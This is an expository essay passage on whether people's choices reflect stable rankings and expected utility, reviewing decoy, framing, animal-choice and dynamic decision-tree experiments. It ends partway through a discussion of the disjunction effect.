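The diner comes from *Games and Decisions*, a 1957 book by R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. A man walks into a modest restaurant in an unfamiliar city, and the waiter offers him salmon or a more expensive steak. He would order steak in a first-rate restaurant, but he doesn't trust this one, so he asks for salmon. Then the waiter comes back and says the kitchen also has snails and frogs' legs. The man detests both, but he changes his order to steak.

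No ranking of the four dishes could produce both orders. But a restaurant that serves snails and frogs' legs probably has a skilled cook, and a skilled cook is less likely to ruin a steak. Say a good steak is worth 10 to him, a ruined one 0, and the salmon 6 whoever cooks it, with the prices already taken into account. He should order steak if he thinks the chance of a good cook is above 0.6. Suppose he starts at 0.5, and believes that 60% of good cooks and 10% of bad ones offer snails. After the waiter's news, the chance of a good cook is

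$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.1} \approx 0.86,$$

so steak is now worth about 8.6. His utilities are the same for both orders, and only his beliefs have changed.

This explanation is easy to test. If the waiter adds that the snails and frogs' legs have just sold out, the man should still order steak, because he has as much reason as before to think the cook is good. If the waiter instead offers to fetch snails from the restaurant next door, the man should stay with salmon. And if a friend had told him beforehand that the cook was excellent, he should have ordered steak from the start. If he wants steak only when he could also order snails, wherever they come from, he is not reasoning about the cook, and his choices would count against the expected-utility claim.

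### A worse pen and a more expensive camera

Two well-known effects seem harder to explain this way. In the *attraction effect*, people become more likely to choose one of two options when a third is added that is clearly worse than that option but not clearly worse than the other. In the *compromise effect*, an option becomes more popular when a new option makes it the middle one. The table gives results that Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky published in 1992. A different group of people chose from each menu.

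| Option | Share with two options | Share with three options |
|---|---|---|
| 6 dollars in cash | 64% | 52% |
| Good pen | 36% | 46% |
| Worse pen | – | 2% |
| | | |
| Camera for 170 dollars | 50% | 22% |
| Camera for 240 dollars | 50% | 57% |
| Camera for 470 dollars | – | 21% |

Nobody in these experiments contradicted herself, because each person saw only one of the two menus. To use such data against the stable-ranking claim, we need a condition on shares. *Regularity* requires that adding an option never raise the share of another:

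$$P(x \mid A \cup \{y\}) \le P(x \mid A).$$

Here $P(x \mid A)$ is the share of choices from menu $A$ that go to $x$, and $y$ is the added option. Any group of people with fixed rankings must satisfy it because, by the contraction condition, everyone who would take the good pen from the larger menu would also take it from the smaller one. The same holds for one person whose ranking varies at random from day to day, as long as the variation doesn't depend on the menu.

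Both tables of shares break regularity, since the good pen rises by 10 points and the middle camera by 7. But with roughly a hundred people per group, either rise could be luck. The cheap camera's fall from 50% to 22% is too large to be luck, and it is also hard to explain if buyers have fixed rankings. The people who abandoned it would have to like the most expensive camera best, the cheapest second and the middle one least. A few buyers may have that ranking, but probably not a fifth of all buyers.

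In 1982 Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto first reported the attraction effect, a violation of regularity. They asked students to choose between products such as beers, cars and restaurants, each described by two attributes, for example a price and a quality rating. Adding a dominated product tended to raise the share of students who chose the product that dominated it.

Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported in 2014 that the effect is much more limited than its fame suggests. They could produce it when every attribute was a number, but usually not when people tasted a drink or saw a photo of a hotel room instead of a rating. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that year that the effect needs certain conditions, such as people noticing that one option beats the decoy and not already having a strong preference between the other two. In a 2021 review, Mikhail Spektor, Sudeep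 Bhatia and Sebastian Gluth traced the conflicting results to how researchers arrange the options, how concretely they present the attributes and how long people deliberate.

These limits suggest that some of the effect may come from information after all. A shopper doesn't know whether 20 extra points of "quality" are worth 80 cents, so she may use the products on offer to judge what quality usually costs. She learns more by tasting the drinks. To check this, we could give her a full price list beforehand, or roll a die in front of her to choose the third product, so that she learns nothing from its addition. If adding a worse product still makes her more likely to choose the one that beats it, and she gets the same thing for the same money, then neither of the innocent explanations in the first table applies.

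### Gambles in company

Gambles are useful here because the experimenter can describe them completely. Stewart, Chater and colleagues (2003), in *Prospect Relativity*, asked 91 people to choose one gamble to play for small stakes. The ten gambles ran from a 50% chance of £50, through a 55% chance of £45, to a 95% chance of £5. One group chose from all ten, another from the five riskiest and a third from the five safest.

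If the utility of $x$ pounds is $x^{\gamma}$, a common assumption, then a gamble with a probability $p$ of winning has an expected utility of

$$p\,[100(1-p)]^{\gamma}.$$

This rises until $p = 1/(1+\gamma)$ and falls after that. Someone with $\gamma = 0.25$ likes the 80% chance of £20 best, and on either side of it, she likes gambles less the further they are from it. If we offer her only the riskier half of the list, she should take the safest gamble in it. We can therefore use the choices of the group that saw all ten gambles to predict the other two groups' choices.

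| Choice | Predicted from the full list | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% chance of £30, the safest of the riskier half | 63% | 16% |
| 75% chance of £25, the riskiest of the safer half | 67% | 27% |

People spread their choices across their list, in about the same way whichever half they had, instead of crowding at the end. Stewart and colleagues conclude that people judged how risky a gamble was by comparing it with the others on offer, and had no absolute sense of its risk.

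That is a serious failure for expected utility with this kind of curve, but a smaller one for the stable-ranking claim. The counts are almost perfectly consistent with regularity, since only one gamble had a higher share on the long list than on the short one, and only by one person. So a mixture of fixed rankings could have produced these choices, but many people would need a strange ranking that puts a 90% chance of £10 first and still places a 60% chance of £40 above a 70% chance of £30.

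In another of their experiments, students valued a gamble by picking one of four amounts. One group saw only amounts below the average price that other students had named freely, such as £60, £80, £100 and £120 for a 60% chance of £400. A second group saw only amounts above that average. If the lists made no difference, everyone would pick the amount nearest to her own valuation. Any valuation would be nearest to the top amount on the low list, the bottom amount on the high list, or both, so the shares of students picking those two amounts should add up to at least 100%, but each was picked by less than half of its group. The effect seems to come from the amounts shown at the time, since 14 students who valued a hundred gambles in a row without a list were unaffected by the previous gamble.

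Participants might still have read the list as a hint about what sensible people pay. As with the shopper, the remedy is to pick the list at random in front of them.

Bruhin, Manai and Santos-Pinto (2021), in *Risk and Rationality*, tested whether the rejected lottery matters when people make choices like Allais's. One of their examples is

| | 33% | 66% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 2500 | $z$ | 0 |
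| **Y** | 2400 | $z$ | 2400 |

Most people prefer Y when $z$ is 2400 and X when $z$ is 0, although under expected utility theory, $z$ shouldn't matter. According to prospect theory, people do this because they give too much weight to small probabilities, such as the 1% chance of nothing. They also value each lottery by itself, so it makes no difference whether one draw decides both lotteries or each has its own. According to *salience theory*, people attend most to the cases in which the two lotteries pay very different amounts. If one draw decides both, X and Y pay the same $z$ in the same 66% of cases, so people ignore those cases and the pattern should disappear.

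Participants faced each pair both with separate draws and with a single draw. They showed Allais's pattern more than twice as often with separate draws, but it did not disappear with a single draw. The same comparison also tests the regret explanation, and regret or salience seems to account for some of the pattern but not all of it. Bruhin and colleagues then sorted the participants by the theory that fitted each one best. 38% were prospect-theory types, 34% were salience types and 28% were expected-utility types.

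The percentages depend on the assumption that everyone belongs to one of three types, so they don't show that 28% of people obey expected utility theory. But the sorting did predict behavior in a further test. Participants chose between two new lotteries and later valued each one separately, and the salience types contradicted their own choices about 1.5 times as often as the others. The expected-utility claim fails for the prospect-theory types, but they may still have a fixed ranking of lotteries. Both claims are doubtful for the salience types, because how they value a lottery depends on what else they could have chosen.

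The context that affects a choice can also be part of the gamble itself. Honda and Sun (2024), in *Non-Allais Paradox and Context-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, describe someone choosing between two lotteries that both give her a 90% chance of nothing. With the other 10%, she would rather have an even chance of 100 or 200 dollars than a sure 150. If both lotteries instead give her 90 dollars with 90% probability, she prefers the 150. This violates independence, because the 90% part is the same in both lotteries and so shouldn't affect her choice. In their model, the probability of a disappointing prize determines which utility function she uses. The model is very flexible if every probability can have its own function, so they also study a version with only two functions and one threshold. It is easier to check whether her choices fit this version.

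### The same outcome in other words

Changing the description but not the menu should be the cleanest test. In *Framing as Path-Dependence*, Gold and List (2002) recount the best-known example, which Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. A disease threatens to kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72% took the certain option. A second group chose between 400 people dying for certain and a one-third chance that nobody would die, and 78% took the gamble. If the groups were alike, at least half of all participants would have taken the certain option under the first wording and the gamble under the second, since 72% and 78% add up to 150%.

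A defender can say that the two wordings gave people different information. "200 people will be saved" might mean that at least 200 will be, with hope for the rest, while "400 people will die" sounds like at least 400 will. An experimenter can test this by telling both groups that exactly 200 will live and exactly 400 will die, and varying only which number comes first. If the difference between the groups' choices disappears, participants given the original wordings were comparing different outcomes. If it remains, the stable-ranking claim fails when outcomes are defined only by who lives and who dies.

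Misunderstanding is a less likely explanation when people's preferences depend on whether they are asked to choose between options or to price them. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 2 dollars and another with a 20% chance of winning 9 dollars, each with a loss of 50 cents otherwise. People tended to choose the first but ask a higher price for the second. In a casino, 81% of those who chose the safer gamble put a higher price on the riskier one. Some of them repeatedly paid the experimenters to swap the two gambles back and forth, a form of exploitation that philosophers usually discuss only as a hypothetical.

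Gold and List explain such reversals by the order in which people consider things. Suppose someone is inclined to accept both "never gamble with lives that you could save for certain" and "never condemn anyone to certain death". These principles conflict in the disease problem. She accepts whichever comes to mind first, draws its consequence, and overrules the other. The word "saved" brings the first principle to mind, and "die" brings the second. Gold and List prove that, under certain conditions, the order can affect a person's decision if and only if her initial inclinations contradict each other in this hidden way. An experimenter could test the explanation by asking everyone about both principles, in a controlled order, before they choose. If the explanation is right, that order should affect their choices more than the wording does.

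The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that some framing effects are rational, most fully in his 2020 book *Frame It Again*. His example is Agamemnon, who can sail to Troy only if he sacrifices his daughter to the goddess Artemis. Agamemnon would rather follow Artemis's will than fail his fleet, and he would rather fail his fleet than murder his daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez thinks these preferences can be reasonable, because each description brings out considerations that matter and no neutral description captures them all.

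Even if he is right about Agamemnon, the defence doesn't obviously extend to the disease problem, where each participant saw only one description and couldn't weigh it against the other. It also doesn't support the stable-ranking claim. If the outcomes are the things that happen, Agamemnon has no stable ranking of them. His being reasonable doesn't weaken this counterexample and makes it more interesting. We could count "murdering my daughter" and "following Artemis's will" as two outcomes, but then we can predict his choice only if we know beforehand which description he will have in mind.

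### Hungry starlings

Animals' choices also change with the menu, and wording can't be the cause because animals don't read the question. Shafir, Waite and Smith (2002), in *Context-dependent violations of rational choice in honeybees (Apis mellifera) and gray jays*, found that bees and jays changed their relative preference between two options when a third was introduced. *Irrational choices in hummingbird foraging behaviour* (2002) reports that seven birds violated regularity, the principle that adding an option should not make an existing one more likely to be chosen, when a decoy worse than the other two options was added.

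Some such changes are compatible with fixed rankings. Bateson (2002) found no violation of regularity in starlings, but adding a third option strengthened their preference for their favourite over their second choice. This breaks a stricter condition, the *constant-ratio rule*, which requires the ratio between two options' shares to stay the same when another option is added. A bird whose ranking varies at random can easily break that rule. If it picks A 60% of the time and B 40%, and C then takes 20 percentage points from B alone, the ratio of A to B rises from 1.5 to 3, but regularity still holds.

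Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, suspected that hunger was a simpler explanation for decoy effects in animals. People can be told what the options are, but animals have to learn about them by eating, so a different menu during training may leave an animal more or less hungry at the time of the test. Someone who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner and ice cream to lamb afterwards isn't inconsistent, because the same food does something different for her. If hunger explains the decoy effects, they belong with the cases in which the context changes what the agent gets.

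Their starlings chose between a larger meal after a longer delay and a smaller meal after a shorter one. Two decoys each gave less food per second of delay than either meal. Because the birds also waited a minute between meals, one decoy left them better fed over a session than the other. The researchers compared the birds' preference for the larger meal in three conditions. In the table, $p$ is the probability of a difference at least this large if the treatment had no effect.

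| Condition | Did the less-fed treatment strengthen the preference for the larger meal? |
|---|---|
| No decoys; extra food imitates the effect of each decoy on intake | Yes ($p < 0.01$) |
| Decoys present; intake differs | Apparently ($p = 0.06$) |
| Decoys present; extra food equalizes intake | No sign of it ($p = 0.68$) |

Differences in hunger produced the effect even without decoys, which did not produce it on their own. The birds whose intake differed also appeared to break regularity, but only when the researchers compared choices across the two treatments. Within a treatment, the birds were equally well fed, and the decoy's presence at the moment of choice made no detectable difference.

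A defender ought to rescue a theory this way, with an explanation that can be tested. The researchers measured the effect of hunger in birds that had no decoys, used it to predict the direction of the decoy effect, and then predicted that extra food would remove the decoy effect. Any of these results could have come out differently, so "the birds were hungrier" is not an empty explanation like "she must have felt like getting wet". The evidence is still thin, because each decoy group had six birds and one result just misses the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Schuck-Paim and colleagues don't claim that hunger explains every such finding.

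They suggest it might explain an earlier experiment with jays. Some of the jays had repeatedly chosen between one raisin and three, and had collected about 62 raisins each. The others had only been offered single raisins and had collected about 25. All of them then chose between one raisin a short way inside a tube and three raisins further in, where a jay may feel less safe. The jays that had collected fewer raisins were more willing to go in for three, as we might expect if they were hungrier.

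However, Nevai and colleagues (2007) report that gray jays tended to accept *more* danger to get food after being given extra. They also explain this by the bird's state, using a more complicated model. They may be right, but if being well fed can make a jay either bolder or more careful, "it was in a different state" fits any result. The starling experiment avoided this problem because the researchers measured the direction of the effect first.

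Training can be a problem in the wild as well. Jarvis, Banks and colleagues (2026), in *A phantom decoy shifts wild forager decisions in a natural environment*, gave wallabies in an Australian forest two foods they liked equally. At some sites there was also a better food under a wire mesh, which the wallabies could smell but not eat. The wallabies there were more likely to switch away from the food that resembled it. But for two days beforehand, the mesh had been off and they could eat the better food, while wallabies at the comparison sites had only an empty container. They may have had enough of what the better food contained. The portions were small, so this may not matter much, but one could check by offering the better food for two days and then taking it away entirely.

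The wallabies might also have learned from the smell what they could expect to eat later. A forum post, *The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives*, points out that an agent may prefer A to B when it expects more B later, without preferring A to B in general. Food that a forager can't reach may therefore affect its choice by changing what it expects to eat later.

### Predicting choices in a new context

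It would be better to have a theory of how context matters than to explain each effect after it turns up. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, propose one. An option in a context has many properties, and the agent cares about only some of them. If $P(x,K)$ is the set of properties that option $x$ has in context $K$, and $M(K)$ is the set of properties that the agent cares about in that context, then she perceives the option as

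$$x_K = P(x,K) \cap M(K).$$

She has one fixed ranking of these bundles of properties, and she picks the option whose bundle ranks highest.

In this formula, context can affect $P(x,K)$, because some properties relate an option to its surroundings, such as being the last apple in the basket. It can also affect $M(K)$, because the surroundings may change what she cares about. Dietrich and List illustrate both effects with guests at a dinner party. Pauline likes big fruit but is too polite to take the last fruit of its kind, so she takes a small apple from a basket with two small apples and one big banana. William does the same, but when somebody adds a small chocolate-covered pear, the smell makes him forget his manners and he takes the banana.

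If we now offer them two small plums and one big peach, fruits neither has chosen before, we can't use a ranking of apples and bananas to predict what they will take. Bermúdez made this complaint about standard choice theory in 2009, arguing that a ranking can only predict choices between options it already covers. If we use the options' properties, we can predict that both guests will take a small plum, but that William will take the peach instead if there is chocolate in the basket.

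As with outcomes, we have to limit the properties in advance, or every pattern of choices fits the theory. With a short list, such as size, politeness and the presence of chocolate, many patterns don't fit. For example, someone violates the theory if they take a big apple rather than a small pear today, and a small apple rather than a big pear tomorrow. Dietrich and List also require that if two contexts share all the listed features of contexts, the agent cares about the same things in both. So a defender who says that William stopped caring about politeness has to name something about the context that would make him stop caring again.

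We often can't tell from choices alone which of the two ways context affected them. A person who shows the attraction effect may like having an option that beats another, as a bargain hunter does. Or the worse pen may only draw her attention to what is good about the better one. Both explanations fit the same purchases. Dietrich and List prove that whenever context changes what an agent cares about, her choices can be explained equally well by supposing that she cares about the same things in every context, including features of the context itself. They suggest using other evidence, such as what people say about their reasons, and preferring explanations that don't attribute more motives than necessary.

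They call any motive that depends on context non-consequentialist, since the agent responds to more than the option she ends up with. In their example, a professor votes for a university reform if the dean has followed the proper procedures and against it if not, although the reform would be the same. Under the stable-ranking claim, whether the professor is choosing by consequences depends on the list. If "a reform passed by improper means" was on it from the start, he is, and we should expect him to object to improper means in other votes too.

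The theory fits the diner less well because it doesn't include beliefs. It could describe him as caring whether snails are on the menu, which would match both of his orders. But it would then wrongly predict that he switches to steak when the waiter offers to bring snails from next door. To predict his order correctly, we have to say what he infers about the cook from seeing snails on the menu.

How far we can trust a prediction about a new context depends on what we have already observed. Dietrich and List's most cautious predictions cover only contexts that offer the same bundles of properties as some earlier one. Their bolder predictions also cover contexts that match an earlier one only in the properties the agent cares about, on the assumption that nothing new in the context will change which properties those are. An observer who has never seen William near chocolate will think he is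 like Pauline, and will predict his behavior correctly at every party until pears are served.

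## Testing with decision trees that lead to the same outcomes

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage described a man buying a car for $2,134.56. The man orders it with a radio installed, for $2,228.41, because the difference seems trifling. But if he already had the car, he wouldn't spend $93.85 on a radio. Whether he decides in one step or two, he can end up with the car alone for the lower price or with the car and the radio for the higher one, yet his choice depends on how the decision is laid out. Savage thought that the buyer would see his mistake once he reflected.

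A *decision tree* is a diagram of such a layout. At some points the agent chooses a branch, and at others chance determines the branch. Every path ends in an outcome. If the tree-independence claim is true, people should choose the same way in different trees that lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities.

Peter Hammond uses "consequentialism" for a version of this claim, that behaviour depends only on the outcomes a decision tree makes available. His 1988 proof connects the claim with expected utility, and *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond 2022) refines the proof.

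### From trees to expected utility

Hammond assumes that the agent would choose something in any finite decision tree, and that she behaves in each part of a tree as she would if that part were the whole tree.

Suppose that the woman with the umbrella never has ties between options, and that she takes the umbrella when she could also take the raincoat or nothing. Now we split her decision into two steps. She first decides whether to go out with nothing, and if not, she picks the umbrella or the raincoat. The tree offers the same three outcomes, so she must still end up with the umbrella, which means picking it over the raincoat in the second step. That step could also be a whole tree by itself, so she must pick the umbrella when those two are her only options, as the contraction condition requires.

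It also makes her ranking transitive. Suppose she picks A over B and B over C. Offered all three, she can't pick B, since the contraction condition would then require her to pick B over A. She can't pick C either, since she would have to pick C over B. So she picks A, and by the same condition she picks A over C.

Next we add chance. With probability $p$ she gets to choose between A and B, and otherwise she gets C. Seen from the start of the tree, she is choosing between two lotteries, and she should choose as if somebody offered her those lotteries directly. But once she reaches the choice, she should behave as if A and B were all there had ever been. So for any two options A and B,

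$$A \succsim B \quad\text{if and only if}\quad pA + (1-p)C \;\succsim\; pB + (1-p)C,$$

where $\succsim$ means "is at least as good as". This is the independence axiom, which Allais's choices violate.

The probability $p$ has to be above zero. If she had no chance of reaching the choice, both plans would give her C for certain, so both would be acceptable. She would then have to be indifferent between A and B whatever they were. Hammond therefore leaves out branches with zero probability.

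The last ingredient is *continuity*. If A is better than B and B is better than C, there must be some gamble between A and C that is exactly as good as B. This excludes someone who would refuse even the tiniest risk of death for any amount of money. We can now give her best outcome a utility of 1 and her worst a utility of 0. The utility of any other outcome $x$ is the chance of the best outcome, with the worst otherwise, that she finds exactly as good as $x$. By independence, we can replace every outcome in a lottery with its matching gamble. A lottery that gives $x_i$ with probability $p_i$ is then as good as getting the best outcome with probability

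$$\sum_i p_i\,u(x_i),$$

which is the lottery's expected utility. She wants the best outcome to be as likely as possible, so she picks the lottery with the highest expected utility.

Hammond uses similar trees for events with unknown probabilities and derives the sure-thing principle, which rules out Ellsberg's pattern too. So anyone whose choices show Allais's or Ellsberg's pattern must violate at least one of his assumptions, and experimenters can try to find out which.

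### Risks already borne

In 1989 the economist Mark Machina objected that people can have good reason to care about risks they have already taken. His example is a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either of them outright. She tosses, and Abigail wins. Benjamin then argues that she ought to toss again, because she prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat. She refuses because he has had his chance.

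The mother can still give the treat to Abigail, give it to Benjamin or toss a coin, as she could at the start. She chooses differently because of what has happened since, and she seems perfectly reasonable.

Hammond replies that outcomes should include everything the agent cares about. The mother cares about fairness, so "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Abigail gets the treat because I gave it to her", and she hasn't changed her mind. Hammond also counts the feeling of regret as part of the outcome.

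This is a good reply about the mother, but it can weaken the proof. The argument for independence requires putting the same A and B in a tree with a chance event and in a tree without one. If A is "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss", the mother can't choose it in a tree without a toss. If every past risk becomes part of the outcome, no behaviour can violate the tree-independence claim. So this redescription, like any other, has to lead to a new prediction. For example, if the mother cares about fairness, she should toss again when she discovers that the coin had two heads.

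What might have happened can matter in games as well. *Consequentialism in dynamic games* (Perea, 2025) gives an example in which you are about to walk out of a discussion with your friend Barbara. You will slam the door if you think she would have started shouting had you stayed, and leave calmly otherwise. If outcomes include only what people actually do, you aren't choosing by consequences, because Barbara never gets the chance to shout. You may be choosing by consequences if outcomes also include what she would have done.

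Once the outcomes are fixed, Perea separates two claims about how a player ranks her strategies. Under *preference-based consequentialism*, her ranking of two strategies depends only on how likely she thinks each one makes the various outcomes. Under *utility-based consequentialism*, a utility function on the outcomes also has to produce that ranking. The utility-based claim implies the preference-based one, but Perea shows that the converse fails, using a three-player game in which one player doesn't fully observe the earlier moves. This player's preferences depend only on the probabilities of outcomes, but the strength of her preference for $x$ over $y$, plus that for $y$ over $z$, doesn't equal that for $x$ over $z$. Under some further assumptions, the two claims are equivalent if everyone can see all past moves.

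Hammond's argument doesn't have this gap, presumably because his agent has to choose in every finite tree, which gives many more comparisons than one game does. But nobody can observe a person's choices in every tree. A researcher who finds that a player responds only to outcomes still needs more evidence to conclude that the player has a utility function.

### Eight pounds or a gamble on fourteen

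The prizes and probabilities in the next table come from *Are Bygones Bygones?* (Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer, 2010). The safe option pays £8, and the risky one may pay £14.

| Version | When she chooses | Safe option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Isolated choice** | There is no earlier draw | £8 for certain | 80% chance of £14 |
| **Final choice** | After surviving a draw with a 75% chance of leaving her with nothing | £8 for certain | 80% chance of £14 |
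| **Planned choice** | Before that draw, and she can't change her mind | £8 if she survives | 80% chance of £14 if she survives |
| **Single-stage choice** | Before a single draw that settles everything | 25% chance of £8 | 20% chance of £14 |

The chance of surviving and then winning £14 is $0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.2$, so the last three trees all lead to the same two lotteries. In problems like this, many people take the £8 in the isolated choice but the 20% chance of £14 in the single-stage choice. Economists call this the *common-ratio effect*, because the chance of winning with the risky option is 0.8 times the chance with the safe option in both. If we set $u(0)=0$ and $u(14)=1$, the isolated choice implies

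$$u(8) > 0.8,$$

and the single-stage choice implies

$$0.25\,u(8) < 0.2, \quad\text{so}\quad u(8) < 0.8.$$

Somebody who makes both choices must switch from safe to risky somewhere between the table's top and bottom rows. *Consequential consistency* requires her isolated and final choices to be the same, so if they differ, something about the past affects her choice. *Dynamic consistency* requires her planned and final choices to be the same. Someone who violates it may still consider only future outcomes each time she chooses, but she doesn't want to carry out the plan she would have made. She might also switch between the planned and single-stage choices, perhaps because she didn't multiply the probabilities.

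Machina expects agents to violate consequential consistency. On his account, an agent who has survived the draw still evaluates each option as part of the whole tree. She compares a 20% chance of £14 with a 25% chance of £8, as she did at the start, and so she gambles. She sticks to her plan but chooses differently than she would have without the draw.

### Where people switch

Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, tested four principles of this kind separately, with real money. The one that failed was "timing independence", the principle that people choose the same way whether they commit themselves before a draw or choose after it. Each participant made one choice, so the researchers compared groups. Busemeyer, Weg and colleagues (2000), in *Dynamic and Consequential Consistency of Choices Between Paths of Decision Trees*, summarize the results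 as showing that planned choices differed significantly from final ones, but final choices did not differ significantly from isolated ones. This is evidence against the idea that people make a plan and follow it, but not against the idea that they choose by looking ahead.

The 2010 experiment was a harder test of whether the past matters. Some of the 377 participants saw eight grey squares on a computer screen. One group had to pick a single square, knowing that six of the eight would end the task with nothing. Another had to pick six squares one after another, knowing that one of the eight would end the task with nothing. Participants in both groups had a 25% chance of reaching the choice between £8 and the gamble. A third group went straight to that choice.

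| Before the choice | People who got to choose | Share who gambled |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier risk | 48 | 56% |
| One risky pick | 50 | 48% |
| Six risky picks | 46 | 52% |

The differences are no larger than we would expect from chance. With about 50 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect, but Machina's account predicts a large one. In hypothetical questions afterwards, about 53% of participants preferred gambles like this one to a sure amount, and 88% preferred them when both options had much lower chances of paying out. If people who got through the draw still considered the whole tree, close to 88% of them should have gambled. Only 4 of the 144 people who made the choice mentioned the past when asked for their reasons.

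Planning can also fail when the risky option involves something unpleasant. Busemeyer and colleagues ran five experiments with a total of 208 students. In most of them, a participant at each stage of a decision tree either paid a cent to continue or took four cents and stopped. Chance could also stop her, and if she kept paying, she had about a 50% chance of reaching the final stage. There she could take 50 cents or accept a gamble with an even chance of winning $1.20. If she lost, she had to do between 10 and 50 addition problems.

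When people faced the same choice twice in these experiments, they changed their answers roughly 30% of the time, so the researchers used that rate as a baseline. Planned and final choices disagreed 8 percentage points more often than the baseline, a significant difference. Isolated and final choices disagreed only 1 point more often. In the experiments at Indiana University, people mostly planned to gamble and then decided not to. Busemeyer and colleagues explain this with a theory that people pay more attention to both attractive and unpleasant results as they get closer, but that for most people, attention to the unpleasant ones increases more.

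The evidence that the past made no difference is a little weaker than the 1-point figure suggests. In the two sets of Indiana data, people gambled in 48% and 50% of final choices, against 43% and 44% of isolated ones. Neither difference is significant, but both are in the same direction. Selection might explain them, because anyone who disliked the gamble could have stopped earlier. The only failure these experiments clearly establish is that participants didn't stick to their plans. Participants did respond to what lay ahead, gambling less when the arithmetic they risked having to do was longer.

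People also depart from their plans when they invest. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, 2025) compared people's plans with their later decisions, using data from a brokerage and a series of experiments. People planned to keep taking risks after gains and to stop after losses, but they tended to do the opposite. More of them accepted a risk when they could commit to their plan, so some probably foresaw that they wouldn't otherwise keep to it.

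Some failures have to do with probabilities rather than with the past or with plans. *When Allais meets Ulysses* tested several of these principles on the same people and found that the size of the probabilities plays an important role in whether people treat a gamble in stages like a single gamble with the same overall chances. Someone who treats the two differently may be choosing by consequences but miscalculating how likely they are.

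### When the news removes a hedge

Ellsberg's problem allows a similar test. Dominiak, Dürsch and Lefort (2009), in *A Dynamic Ellsberg Urn Experiment*, told participants that an urn held 10 yellow balls and 20 others, each blue or green. Participants chose between a bet on yellow and a bet on blue, and between a bet on "yellow or green" and a bet on "blue or green". People who dislike unknown probabilities pick yellow in the first choice and "blue or green" in the second, which is Ellsberg's pattern.

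They then answered both questions again for the case in which the ball was not green, which left a choice between yellow and blue in each. Anyone who considers only what can still happen should give the same answer twice, while anyone who sticks to her original bets will pick yellow in one question and blue in the other. Of the 46 people who disliked unknown probabilities, 35 gave the same answer twice, 6 stuck to their original bets and 5 did neither.

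If people chose at random, half would give the same answer twice and a quarter would stick to any particular pair of bets. Dominiak and colleagues checked their results against these rates. Among participants who were not neutral about unknown probabilities, 79% gave the same answer twice and 12% stuck to their original bets. This group therefore passed the test of looking forward more often than chance would explain, but passed the test of sticking to their bets less often than chance.

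In that experiment, people only had to suppose that the ball wasn't green. In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism Under Ambiguity*, Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2021) gave 157 participants actual information about the card they were betting on. A bag held 100 odd-numbered and 100 even-numbered cards. Each hundred had 33 red cards and 67 that were blue or yellow, in unknown proportions that were the same for both hundreds. Participants picked one colour to bet on if the card was odd and one if it was even. Betting on blue for odd and yellow for even is a perfect hedge, since 67 of the 200 cards win however the colours are split. Betting on red for both wins with 66. Participants then learned whether the card was odd or even and could choose again. At that point the hedge no longer works, because a bet on blue has an unknown chance of winning, while a bet on red wins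 with 33 cards out of 100.

Among the 51 participants who disliked unknown probabilities, 22 had chosen a hedge, and 17 of those switched to red after the news. Of the 51, 47% violated dynamic consistency and 26% violated consequential consistency. The 26% may be mostly noise, because 21% of the participants who were neutral about unknown probabilities also violated each principle. The 26% figure also depends on participants having thought about this bag the same way as an earlier one that a different person had filled.

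People who switch to red are still choosing by what can happen next. But they would have chosen differently if they had to commit beforehand, so the tree-independence claim is false of them. Their switch isn't evidence of bad planning, because Bleichrodt and colleagues hadn't told them that they would get news and a second choice. To test whether people can plan for such a change of mind, we would have to warn them about it and let them commit in advance.

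### After bad luck

Some researchers find that earlier chance events affect later choices. In a conference poster, *Consequential Inconsistency in Dynamic Decision Making*, Sztajnkrycer and Hotaling gave 64 people trees in which the same choice appeared after a good chance event and after a bad one. People took more risks after the bad event. *Gambling for redemption*, a preprint, reports the same effect in three experiments. However, Sztajnkrycer and Hotaling (2024), in a conference abstract with the same title as the poster, report more risk-taking after good events. Because the results conflict, it would be unwise to rely on either until others have repeated the experiments.

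These results don't necessarily conflict with the grey squares experiment. There, everyone with bad luck left with nothing and had no choice to make, so the researchers could compare good luck only with no luck at all. Contestants on the television show *Deal or No Deal* also seem to take different risks after good and bad luck, but by then they face different prizes, so we can't tell whether their earlier luck or the prizes caused the difference.

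The effect counts against different claims depending on why it occurs. The preprint compares three explanations. People may commit the gambler's fallacy and expect good luck to follow bad, in which case they choose by consequences but have false beliefs about how likely those consequences are. Or the earlier event may shift the reference point from which they measure gains and losses. The third explanation, which fitted most participants best, is that they had a goal in mind and gambled to make up for their bad luck.

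If so, consequential consistency fails when outcomes are defined as sums of money. A defender might add "I made up for my bad luck" to the list of outcomes. If that explains the extra risks, people should stop taking them once an unexpected payment covers their earlier loss.

### A gamble with the last result unknown

In 1992 Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir described a violation that seems harder to excuse. They asked students to imagine that they had just played a gamble with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, and could now play it again. If they had won the first time, 69% wanted to play again, and if they had lost, 59% did. But only 36% wanted to play again if they didn't yet know the result. Tversky and Shafir called this the *disjunction effect*.

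Somebody who plays again after winning prefers an even chance of $400 or $100 to a sure $200. If she also plays again after losing, she prefers an even chance of gaining $100 or losing $200 to a sure loss of $100. Since she would play again in either case, the sure-thing principle requires her to play again when she doesn't know whether she won or lost.

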